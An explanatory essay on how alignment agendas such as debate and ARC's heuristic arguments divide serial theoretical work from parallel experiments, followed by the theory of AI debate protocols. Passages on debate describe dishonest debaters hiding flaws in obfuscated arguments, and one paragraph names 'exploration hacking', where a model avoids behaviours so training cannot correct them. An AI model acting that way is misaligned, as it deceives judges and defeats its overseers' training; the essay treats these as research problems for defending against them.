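# Alignment research agendas with a small theoretical core and many supporting experiments

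## Serial and parallel work in alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check them. A system may misread an instruction, but developers already have a commercial reason to fix that, because misunderstanding users makes a product less valuable. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that understands what people want and does not act on it. Paul Christiano, a theorist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, made this distinction in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

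An alignment agenda is a research programme with one proposed route to alignment and an order in which to solve the problems along it. In some agendas, a few people develop a theory step by step (the core), while many others run experiments and work on separable problems around it (the periphery). Debate, heuristic arguments and developmental interpretability are all organized roughly this way.

Debate trains two AI systems to argue over a question while a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that people can supervise answers they could not check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018, and Irving has since led work on its theory at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

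The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that Christiano founded, leads work on heuristic arguments. This research aims to find ways to estimate how a neural network will behave by reasoning about its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The estimates fall short of proof, and new findings can correct them.

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network as it trains. It uses singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of a model's errors. The nonprofit Timaeus leads the research, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet has shaped much of the theory.

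The usual argument for dividing the labour this way is that adding people speeds up parallel work but not serial work. Parallel work can be split among people because nobody needs anyone else's results, while each step of serial work needs the result of the step before. If alignment contains a long stretch of serial work, a field can hire thousands of people and still run out of time.

The worry dates back to at least 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He argued that work on "friendly" AI (roughly, aligned AI) would be more mathematical than work on unfriendly AI and would depend more on insights that build on one another, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. He thought the most likely cause of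 failure was the serial depth of the research that safety required.

### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later illustrated the idea with hypothetical numbers. In his example, it takes 1,000 person-years to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take one person five years each, and people can work on all the pieces at once. The remaining 100 form four chains, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it.

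The 900 person-years divide into 180 five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, assuming that a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). Extra people don't shorten the four chains, which take 25 years with one person working on each in parallel. The whole project would take ten people 100 years, twenty people 50 years, and either forty or four hundred people 25 years.

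If AGI is 26 years away, the project finishes with a year to spare. If something brings AGI forward by two years, to year 24, all four chains are still a year from completion, even if all 180 pieces are done. Soares directed this argument at researchers who made AI systems more capable and defended the work by saying it helped alignment even more. In his model, these researchers use up scarce calendar time on parallel work that could have been done by hiring more people.

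Computer scientists have a general formula for this kind of limit, Amdahl's law, which they named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *s* of a job is serial and *n* workers split the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

S(n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and S(n) approaches 1/*s*. In Soares's model the longest chain takes 25 of the 1,000 person-years and the other three chains run beside it, so *s* is 0.025 and the ceiling is a factor of 40. One person would need 1,000 years, and no crowd can do it in less than 25. (Amdahl's formula has the serial part and the parallel part take turns. In Soares's model they overlap, which is why forty people are already enough to reach the ceiling.)

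Research in general can be parallelized only so far. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, adds that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be parallelized.

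Soares's figures are also illustrations, and he said that his real picture was more complicated. But his conclusion depends only on the length of the longest chain and the time left, not on the nine-to-one ratio. If the longest chain took ten years, losing two years out of 26 would make no difference.

### Which work is serial

Soares's rule of thumb was that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and more serial the more it needs a good conceptual framework. His clearest example of parallel work was many people using good tools to work out what an artificial mind is thinking. He put the search for a theory of minds and optimisation, or just for the right concepts to think about them with, at the serial end. He placed much of today's alignment research in between.

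Soares based his expectation that concepts would come slowly on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubted that anyone could have reached general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without some researcher withdrawing for years to rework the ideas. He also thought that fields often grow up around subtly wrong framings, which are replaced when a later generation learns enough of the technical machinery to see the problem while still young enough to fix it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, and Soares called even his 25 years optimistic. His evidence is a few famous cases chosen to support his argument, which show that serial stretches of this length occur but not that alignment has one.

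The rule also needs qualification for experiments. As Trammell points out, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more hardware allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Many people can run experiments in parallel, but an experiment whose design depends on the previous one's result has to wait for that result.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, involves both serial and parallel work. Somebody first had to find out how to interpret transformers (the design behind current language models) at all, and that step looks serial. One reader of Soares's argument added that such steps may have to wait until the systems exist. Small image networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that make no sense to people, while the features that larger networks learn from photographs mostly do make sense. If so, some serial work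 cannot start early, and faster progress in AI has a benefit that the toy model leaves out.

Christiano divided the field along similar lines in 2019. He told Wiblin and Harris that there was room for conceptual work on which approaches would still work for very powerful systems, experiments on how people reason and judge arguments, and engineering that turns ideas into trained systems. He wanted more people doing all three, but he found it hard to see how to spend money on the conceptual work beyond adding people who like it and are good at it.

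### Whether researchers "stack"

Soares also claimed that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He observed that each newcomer with the drive to lead research started in a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, and the arrival of John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, each with a programme of their own, did not speed up any of the others. He thought one or two like-minded collaborators and good operational support might double a leader's pace.

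Soares did not think anyone was doing something wrong. The space of possible approaches is very large, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those intuitions point in different directions. He had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work together and had failed, though he allowed that someone else might succeed. He illustrated the consequence with another toy model, in which every leader's programme would work, but only after thirty years of study. The solution then arrives thirty years after the first leader starts, and later leaders do not make it arrive sooner. He granted that real programmes differ in length, so extra ones should help a little.

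This evidence comes from one well-placed observer, and it mostly concerns people who start agendas. Soares's only claim about people who join an existing agenda is his guess of a factor of two, which he gave no measurement to support. For an agenda with a small core, that is the more interesting number, because it is in effect an estimate of how much everyone around the core can do for it.

Several readers thought Soares had drawn too pessimistic a lesson from the thirty-year model. If programmes differ widely and some might succeed early, it makes sense to try many of them. If each of *k* independent programmes has a chance *q* of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 10 per cent, five programmes give about 41 per cent and twenty give about 88. This gain depends on the programmes being independent, and researchers who read the same papers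 may share the same mistakes. It also depends on *q* being above zero. If every programme needs thirty years and AGI is twenty years away, running twenty programmes is no better than running one. One reader, who had simulated bets with a few very large payoffs and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of bets, still conceded this point to Soares.

### Doubts about the serial argument

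One critic observed that Soares drew his examples of serial work almost entirely from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial kinds of work. Engineering often speeds up a great deal when enough people work on it, as it has in wartime. Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can say what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody can, they argued, any number of engineers can get to work.

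That answer assumes that theory has to come first, and Christiano was less sure of this. He told Wiblin and Harris that, as a theorist, he would most like to have the problem solved on paper before anyone builds a very powerful system. But he thought developers might also manage without that, by trying many things, running systems in exotic cases to see how they fail, and keeping what works. Even if this went badly, he gave a better than one-in-three chance that things would turn out well, provided that people recognised the problem and limited how they used AI. If trial and error is enough, Soares's 25-year chains may exist without a good outcome depending on them.

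Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes that safety work involves long chains and that it is less parallel than AI research in general. Christiano doubted the second assumption from the start. In the comments on the 2013 post, he answered that Yudkowsky's position relied on a long list of claims, none of which deserved more than even odds, and he put the probability that all of them were true below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions. He gave odds of between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety contained insight-heavy problems that would parallelise poorly by comparison.

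Christiano's better argument applies even if Yudkowsky is right about those problems. Suppose that a dam is safe only if its builders understand it in theory. It would be odd to conclude that more people working on dams makes the dam less safe because one of them might find a way to build it without that understanding. Christiano wrote that safety could relate to AI research in many other ways, and that parallel effort helps in some of them. A reader of Soares later raised a similar difficulty, which is that AI research may also have chains of steps that must be done in order. If it does, and a researcher's work falls in the parallel part, that work hardly brings AGI closer, and the harm Soares complained of mostly disappears. Soares's argument therefore depends on AGI being reachable without many more serial steps.

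By 2019 Christiano thought that speeding up all AI work by 20 per cent, safety included, would matter little for alignment. He told Wiblin and Harris that everything would happen sooner and that the remaining effects, such as how much computing hardware would exist at the time, were hard to judge either way. These reasons did not depend on parallel work. He and Soares may be talking about different kinds of speed-up, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. If every step of research goes 20 per cent faster, Soares's 25-year chains take 20.8 years, AGI arrives after 21.7, and the chains still finish first. If the extra speed in AI research comes from more people, AGI may arrive after 21.7 years while the chains still take 25. Christiano considered a case of the second kind, a field with twice as many people, half of whom care about the long term. He accepted that it would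 leave less time to think about alignment but still called it a good trade.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, also distinguishes serial from parallel work. It argues that economic growth favours serial projects when productivity rises and the population stays about the same, because each researcher gets more done in a working life. One person can then do in sequence work that would have passed through several people, each starting out ignorant. Another commenter on the 2013 post thought that institutions such as peer review already let many people share naturally serial work, and pointed to how quickly mathematicians had explored new areas. The 25 years in the toy model therefore depend on how fast a person can take each step and how well researchers can pick up one another's results.

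A field can put its serial problems first only if somebody knows which problems are serial and which of those are worth solving, and parallel research may be how they find out. The critic who raised this point thought that the case for putting serial work first gets weaker as that knowledge gets worse, but did not think that this refuted Soares. The point applies directly to agendas with a theoretical core, because an experiment might show in an afternoon that a chain starts from a false assumption, and save someone 25 years. In Soares's arithmetic, nothing found in the 180 pieces can change the length or direction of a chain.

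## What the core, the periphery, feedback and drift are

Defining the parts of an agenda by which parts have to wait for others helps show when an experiment can redirect a theory.

An agenda's core is the longest chain of questions it has to answer in which nobody can answer one without having answered the one before, together with the few people who work on them. The periphery is all the work that people can state, do and judge without waiting for an answer from the core. Feedback is a result from the periphery that changes what the people in the core believe or do next. Drift is when the periphery keeps producing results but no possible result from it would change the core.

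"Longest" here means longest in time, as in Soares's toy model. Project planners call such a chain the critical path. The other chains have slack, so they can run late by some amount without delaying the whole. If a question depends on the core but nothing in the core depends on it, it belongs to neither the core nor the periphery.

### A small dependency graph

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic, without first having to observe a catastrophe in testing. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic estimate is always at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In June 2026, Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, listed what the plan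 needs in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

ARC first has to estimate the average output of a network with random weights. Training then adds structure to the weights, which ARC hopes to detect as it appears and turn into advice for the estimator. The estimator also has to cope with the inputs that people really send, which nobody can describe with a formula. With all this in place, ARC could estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the network to lower it. Most of the graph fits on three lines:

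- random networks → structure added by training → estimating catastrophe and training against it
- random networks → real-world inputs → estimating catastrophe and training against it
- random networks → Turing machines, physical systems and other kinds of computation

The first line is the core, because structure is where ARC knows least. Winer admitted that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Real-world inputs look easier to him, since in a few months they had gone from a mystery to a series of bounded technical questions that ARC had not got round to. The third line is periphery. Nobody studying structure has to wait for an estimator for Turing machines, and whoever builds one can start from the existing methods. (Transformers are a slightly different case. ARC will need an estimator for them eventually, because current language models are transformers,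 but somebody could build it at any time before the last step.)

Winer listed the ingredients without drawing arrows between them, so this graph depends on a judgement about which ingredient will take longest. Someone who expected real-world inputs to be harder than structure would identify a different core.

Debate has a wider graph of claims. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts with a headline claim, that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, and breaks it into the claims that must hold for it to be true. One is that debaters who play the game as well as possible are honest. Another is that training has made the model play that well. This second claim could fail through "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours so that training never acts on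 them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) develops this into a structured argument that a system will not take egregiously harmful actions on its own.

The headline claim depends on all the others, but a researcher can start on exploration hacking today by assuming that somebody will find a good debate protocol. Pfau expected the same sub-problems to matter even if a different method of oversight replaced debate. An argument can rest on fifty premises that fifty people check at the same time, so the number of layers in a diagram of a safety argument's dependencies doesn't show how long the research has to take. That depends on which sub-problems people could start now by assuming an answer to the others, and how much of their work would still be useful if the assumption turned out wrong.

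### Theory in the periphery and experiments in the core

Soares's rule of thumb, from *A note about differential technological development*, treats theory as mostly serial work, which is a reasonable first guess but doesn't fit all theory. ARC's extensions to new kinds of computation are pure theory, and Winer called them "extremely parallelizable". He suggested giving them to academics who each know one class of functions well, such as transformers, Turing machines, or something odd from condensed matter physics.

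ARC has already split up some of its theory in this way. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, treated three quite different problems as instances of the matching sampling principle: the size of a region cut out by random planes, the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle, and the permanent of a random matrix (a relative of the determinant). *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit during which ARC gave a guest with a background in statistical physics small projects suited to that background. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* does something similar for debate, inviting theorists to look for formal guarantees and impossibility results about oversight methods.

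Other theory is much harder to hand out, and it can fail any of the three conditions in the definition. People cannot yet state the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, because, as Winer wrote, nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture. People outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cannot yet do the work on real-world inputs, because it takes too much background. And an outsider with a new estimator may be unable to judge whether it is mechanistic without asking ARC, which has no formal definition of the word. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), people at ARC have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own research.

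The case of real-world inputs differs from the other two because the obstacle is a shortage of people who know enough to help, not a missing answer. Winer did not think this shortage was inherent to the problem, and expected that with some work ARC could separate out modular pieces for academics. Geoffrey Irving called for this more generally in a talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026). Irving wanted alignment researchers to write their problems down clearly, in the language of the disciplines whose help they need. The people who can do that are mostly in the core, so a larger periphery takes some of the core's time.

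Experiments can also form a chain. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people in place of AI systems. Two people who understood a tricky physics question argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, and a judge with less expertise had to pick the right answer. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

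In the first debates, which used free text, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the conversation away from weak points. The team therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Ambiguity then became a problem, because with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept, a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent that cannot confer, and shows the judge any contradiction. With human debaters, the team had to approximate the copies. The next problem was arguments too large for either debater to understand, where an honest debater may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it.

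Four teams probably could not have found these problems in a quarter of the time, because each fix exposed the next weakness. The team described its method as a loop of running debates, identifying a failure, designing a mechanism against it and trying again. These experiments belonged to the core of the debate agenda by the definition above.

The same team had begun with experiments that were easy to run in parallel, planning to show transcripts to many online workers and compare the workers' accuracy statistically with two baselines. It gave this up partly because good judgements were hard to get that way, and partly because debates failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team wanted to know what to fix next, so it chose serial experiments instead, with a high target that it could check quickly, which let it iterate faster.

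### Four kinds of feedback

A result from the periphery can refute an assumption, test a prediction, or give theorists a phenomenon to explain or a method to understand. Theorists need to respond differently to each kind of result.

ARC's clearest refutation came in December 2026. The matching sampling principle promises only that mechanistic estimates keep up with sampling, and ARC had hoped to prove that they can always do slightly better. Averaging *n* random samples gives an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single sample. Add up these errors as the number of samples grows, and the total is

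σ² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which has no limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported estimators that achieve this for several problems, along with a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model had found the counterexample just as they were about to release their paper. (Strictly, it disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time, and this makes the main version very likely false.)

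Checking the counterexample did not require understanding ARC's agenda, and a proof-checking program confirmed it. ARC's researchers still had to study it, because if it had only exploited a loophole in the wording, they would have reworded the conjecture. They concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle but did not refute the matching sampling principle.

Experiments that test predictions are easiest to use when somebody has written the prediction down first. Debate's supporters predict that a judge will do better after hearing two opposed debaters than after hearing one adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment that compared the two, using competitive student debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a prediction in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which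 invited the public to estimate the average output of random networks by any method. ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reported spending most of the effort on an analytic method but getting a better score from refined sampling.

In the third case, the experimenter brings the theorists something they had no prediction about. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the examples of a simulation in which billiard balls turn out to favour one side of the table, and a search algorithm that somebody expected to work 1 per cent of the time but works 99 per cent of the time. People have nearly always managed to explain such surprises in mathematics and physics eventually, but they have not done so with language models. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody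 can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. For ARC, every such measurement is something to explain. Phenomena are therefore easy to supply, and one more will rarely change what the theorists do unless it is simple enough to study or contradicts an explanation they already had.

A working method helps theorists only if they understand why it works. Winer wrote that ARC still learns important lessons each time it builds an estimator for a new architecture, so here the parallel work does inform the core. But someone has to extract those lessons, and competitors for a best-score prize have a reason to keep their methods to themselves. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a review of the contest's published methods, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. An undocumented high score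 can still show theorists that a certain accuracy is possible, which tests a prediction, but they can't learn a method from it.

### A test for drift

Drift is a matter of results that could have happened, so a list of the results that did happen won't reveal it. The practical test is to ask the theorists to name a result that would have changed their next step. Write *a*₀ for the step they plan to take and *a*(*r*) for the step they would take after seeing result *r*. The periphery is adrift if

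*a*(*r*) = *a*₀ for every result *r* that its work could produce.

An experiment passes this test if the theorists' plan depended on its result, whether or not that result was surprising.

The definition mentions both beliefs and steps, but the test uses only steps because changes in plans are easier to check than changes in belief. ARC's counterexample easily passes the test. Hilton and colleagues called it only a small negative update on the matching sampling principle, but they stopped prioritising a line of research that had taken about a person-year and put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

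It is better to ask this question before the result is in, because afterwards almost anyone can describe a finding as influential. ARC's leaders have partly answered it. Christiano called the agenda a specific and falsifiable bet. It depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, which he thought very likely, and on people being able to find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources, which he put at less than even odds. If ARC is going to fail, he thought there was a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months. Winer wrote that good toy examples of structure would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag". These are the right kind of answer, but Winer gave no deadline and neither of them said what ARC would do instead.

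Work can also drift without changing if the core moves away from it. In 2025, the post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that ARC could not make progress without solving "capacity allocation", roughly the problem of choosing which parts of a network's behaviour a limited explanation should focus on. A later comment on the post reported that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need anything like capacity allocation. If the comment is right, work on the problem that was relevant at the start of that year was no longer relevant by the end.

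### Arrangements that look similar

Some research programmes have no theoretical core to drift from. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and judged the methods by how much they improved safety benchmarks without making the model less capable. For deception, the best method also held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times as large. This work didn't depend on a theory or require changes to one. Pfau thought the weakness of a purely empirical approach was that nobody can cover every case in advance, which is a serious objection but doesn't concern drift.

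A funder may also support several theories at once. Irving's talk described AISI's Alignment Project as backing many disparate bets, and listed singular learning theory and heuristic arguments among several ways of looking inside a model. Each of these could have its own core and periphery. An experiment on singular learning theory need not make any difference to ARC, because the two lines of work aren't connected. Irving did want the project to act as "glue", helping researchers see where their work connects with other people's. One example was pairing debate, which judges only what a model outputs, with methods that examine its internals. Once someone finds such a connection, it is fair to ask what feedback passes between the two.

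Applying a finished theory can look like drift because the results don't change the theory. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares ARC's aims with bridge-building, where engineers give quantitative physical reasons for expecting a bridge to stand. Thousands of engineers do this every year without changing Newtonian mechanics, and if a bridge falls, they check the steel and the calculations before they question the theory. The lack of change is harmless here because the work was not meant to help answer an open question in the theory. The test for drift therefore makes sense only for an agenda whose core is unfinished, as it is in debate, heuristic arguments and developmental interpretability.

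### Borderline cases

ARC's contest is about random networks, the first question on its longest chain, but anybody can enter and a program computes the score. The contest's work is easy to classify if we apply the definitions to tasks rather than topics. Lowering the error on these networks is peripheral work, because contestants can do it without waiting for ARC. Working out what a winning entry implies for trained networks is core work, and ARC was unsure whether it could draw general insights from entries written mainly by language models.

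The meaning of "mechanistic" is harder to place. People have built estimators for years without defining it, so by the arrows it does not come first, even though it sounds like ARC's most basic question. Not having a definition mainly limits who can judge the results. This is also why the failed conjecture had been attractive. If mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by a small margin, ARC might have found them by looking for that margin, which is a formal property and so much easier for AI systems to work with. A good deal of work that needs ARC's judgement would then have moved into the periphery. The counterexample rules out the strongest form of this hope, though Hilton and colleagues still sometimes find the margin a useful target to give an AI system.

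Finally, ARC's plan needs a precise account of what behaviour to reward. Winer considered this the most neglected part of the agenda. Working on it productively takes a strong understanding of how ARC's methods would work and a decent knowledge of the rest of alignment, and few people have both. He also thought it would be years before anyone could test the resulting techniques. The work depends on parts of the core, and its results aren't needed until the last step, when ARC would train a model against its estimates. It can therefore be delayed for now without holding up the rest of the agenda. But if nobody starts it until the estimators work, it will lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

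## Debate between AI systems, in theory and in experiments

Papers on debate often name the two AI systems Alice and Bob. Alice answers a question that the judge cannot answer alone, and Bob argues that the answer is wrong. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. Training rewards one debater at the other's expense, so Alice should learn to give true answers if Bob can reliably expose false ones.

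*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice writes a large change to a piece of software, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob objects that a library it calls does not behave as Alice says. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that a different version is installed. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

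### The 2018 theorem

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei formalized this idea using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE.

A polynomial-time judge can take only as many steps as some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than the set of questions a single adviser could settle with a short written proof.

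A small example shows why the judge needs to do so little work. A calculation starts with 5, and each step multiplies by 3, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. The first eight steps give 16, 49, 48, 45, 36, 09, 28 and 85. Suppose Alice claims the eighth number is 95. The judge asks her for the number after step four instead of redoing the calculation. Alice gives 45, which is correct, so Bob accepts the first half and disputes the second. For step six Alice gives 09, which is also correct, and Bob again disputes what follows.

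Two steps remain. If Alice says step seven gives 28, the last step is wrong, because 28 leads to 85. If she says 98, the last step works, but step seven is wrong, because 98 does not follow from 09. Either way, Bob points to the faulty step, and the judge checks it with one multiplication. Alice could have lied earlier, but if the final answer is wrong, at least one half always contains an error.

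Each round halves the disputed stretch, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps. A computer with 50 bits of memory has 2⁵⁰ possible states, about a million billion, and can run for that many steps before it repeats a state. Fifty rounds still narrow the dispute to one step. The number of rounds depends on the computer's memory and not on how long it runs, which is why the theorem covers all of PSPACE. A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), examines how little of a debate the judge has to read.

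### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the debate in the example above because he knew which half of the argument contained the error. Identifying that half was easy with eight steps, but with a million billion steps, only a debater with unlimited computing power could do it. Finding the flawed part of a long argument can be far harder than producing the argument.

The OpenAI debates between people on physics questions revealed this problem. Irving, who had hired Beth Barnes to run the debates, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team got stuck on it. The dishonest debater would give a complicated argument with many parts that sounded right. Neither debater knew where the flaw was, so the honest one could say only that there seemed to be one somewhere. The dishonest debater would answer that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

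Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Barnes gave an example from number theory. The example uses a number that is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none.

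Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that being infeasible. Bob can only guess, and will probably pick a true claim. If Alice splits the range Bob picks into ten again each time, Bob's guesses over *d* rounds lead to a particular factor in about one debate out of 10^*d*.

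Because of this problem, the 2018 theorem no longer applied to any real training method. It remained true for debaters with unlimited computing power, which trained AI systems don't have. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the same problem could affect other methods in which AI systems help to supervise themselves. Nobody had described the problem before the experiments, although Irving said it is easy to describe in theory once somebody has seen it.

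### Doubly-efficient debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a first answer, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Alice must write out the whole argument, one elementary step at a time, and Bob may challenge any step. The argument then contains no large subclaims, so Alice can no longer hide an error inside one that nobody can check.

Some steps call for human judgement, and people do not always agree, so Alice estimates the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge collects many human answers about that step alone and compares them with Alice's estimate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a version of this protocol in which an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least two-thirds of the time against any Bob. The number of human answers needed depends on *K*, which measures how far small errors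 in the steps can shift the conclusion, and does not grow with the length of the argument. However, the constants in the formula are too large to be practical, requiring about 20 million answers even when *K* = 1.

The larger burden falls on Alice, who in the software example would have to document how every piece of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The original debate protocol was attractive because it let the debaters skip nearly all of this work.

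### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to short debates. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, has an easier job than before, because he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question, and Alice breaks it into subclaims again. At each level, Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting whether Bob's earlier estimate is higher or lower than the new estimates imply. At the last level, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human answer.

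Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error is about one point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

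Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, Bob can deny the conclusion while taking only ten points off each. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend too delicately on their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*,

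Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ *ρ* · *ε*

A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has *ρ* = 10. A conclusion that follows the majority of studies has *ρ* = 4 when two-thirds of them support it, because reversing it requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies.

The guarantee has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of dividing the question over *d* levels, an honest Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for every strategy that Alice might use, honest or not, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold Alice's average payoff to

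Pr[Alice is correct] / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + a small error

Together they imply that Alice has an incentive to be honest. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays the best reply, she answers nearly all questions correctly. Only the first half requires stability. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, so a failure makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of unstable arguments, since every line has to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof-checking program.

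Calling the computing power "comparable" also leaves out a large factor. The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, and this factor exceeds a billion for ten subclaims.

The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. The theorists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found the error and repaired it in a revision dated July 2026. By October, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) had gone further in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which replaces Bob's probabilities with a choice. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, and continue from there.

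In one example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and she lists 66 as supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong and a random pick finds an error about a quarter of the time. If Alice lists only 50, a single error can overturn the majority, and Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive. If a random pick finds an error at least once in *ρ* tries at each level, a false answer loses at least one in *ρ*^*d* debates over *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is one debate in 64, whereas an exhaustive check would cover 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

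This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Theorists who want to go beyond stable arguments therefore have to drop that restriction.

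### Experiments on judges' accuracy

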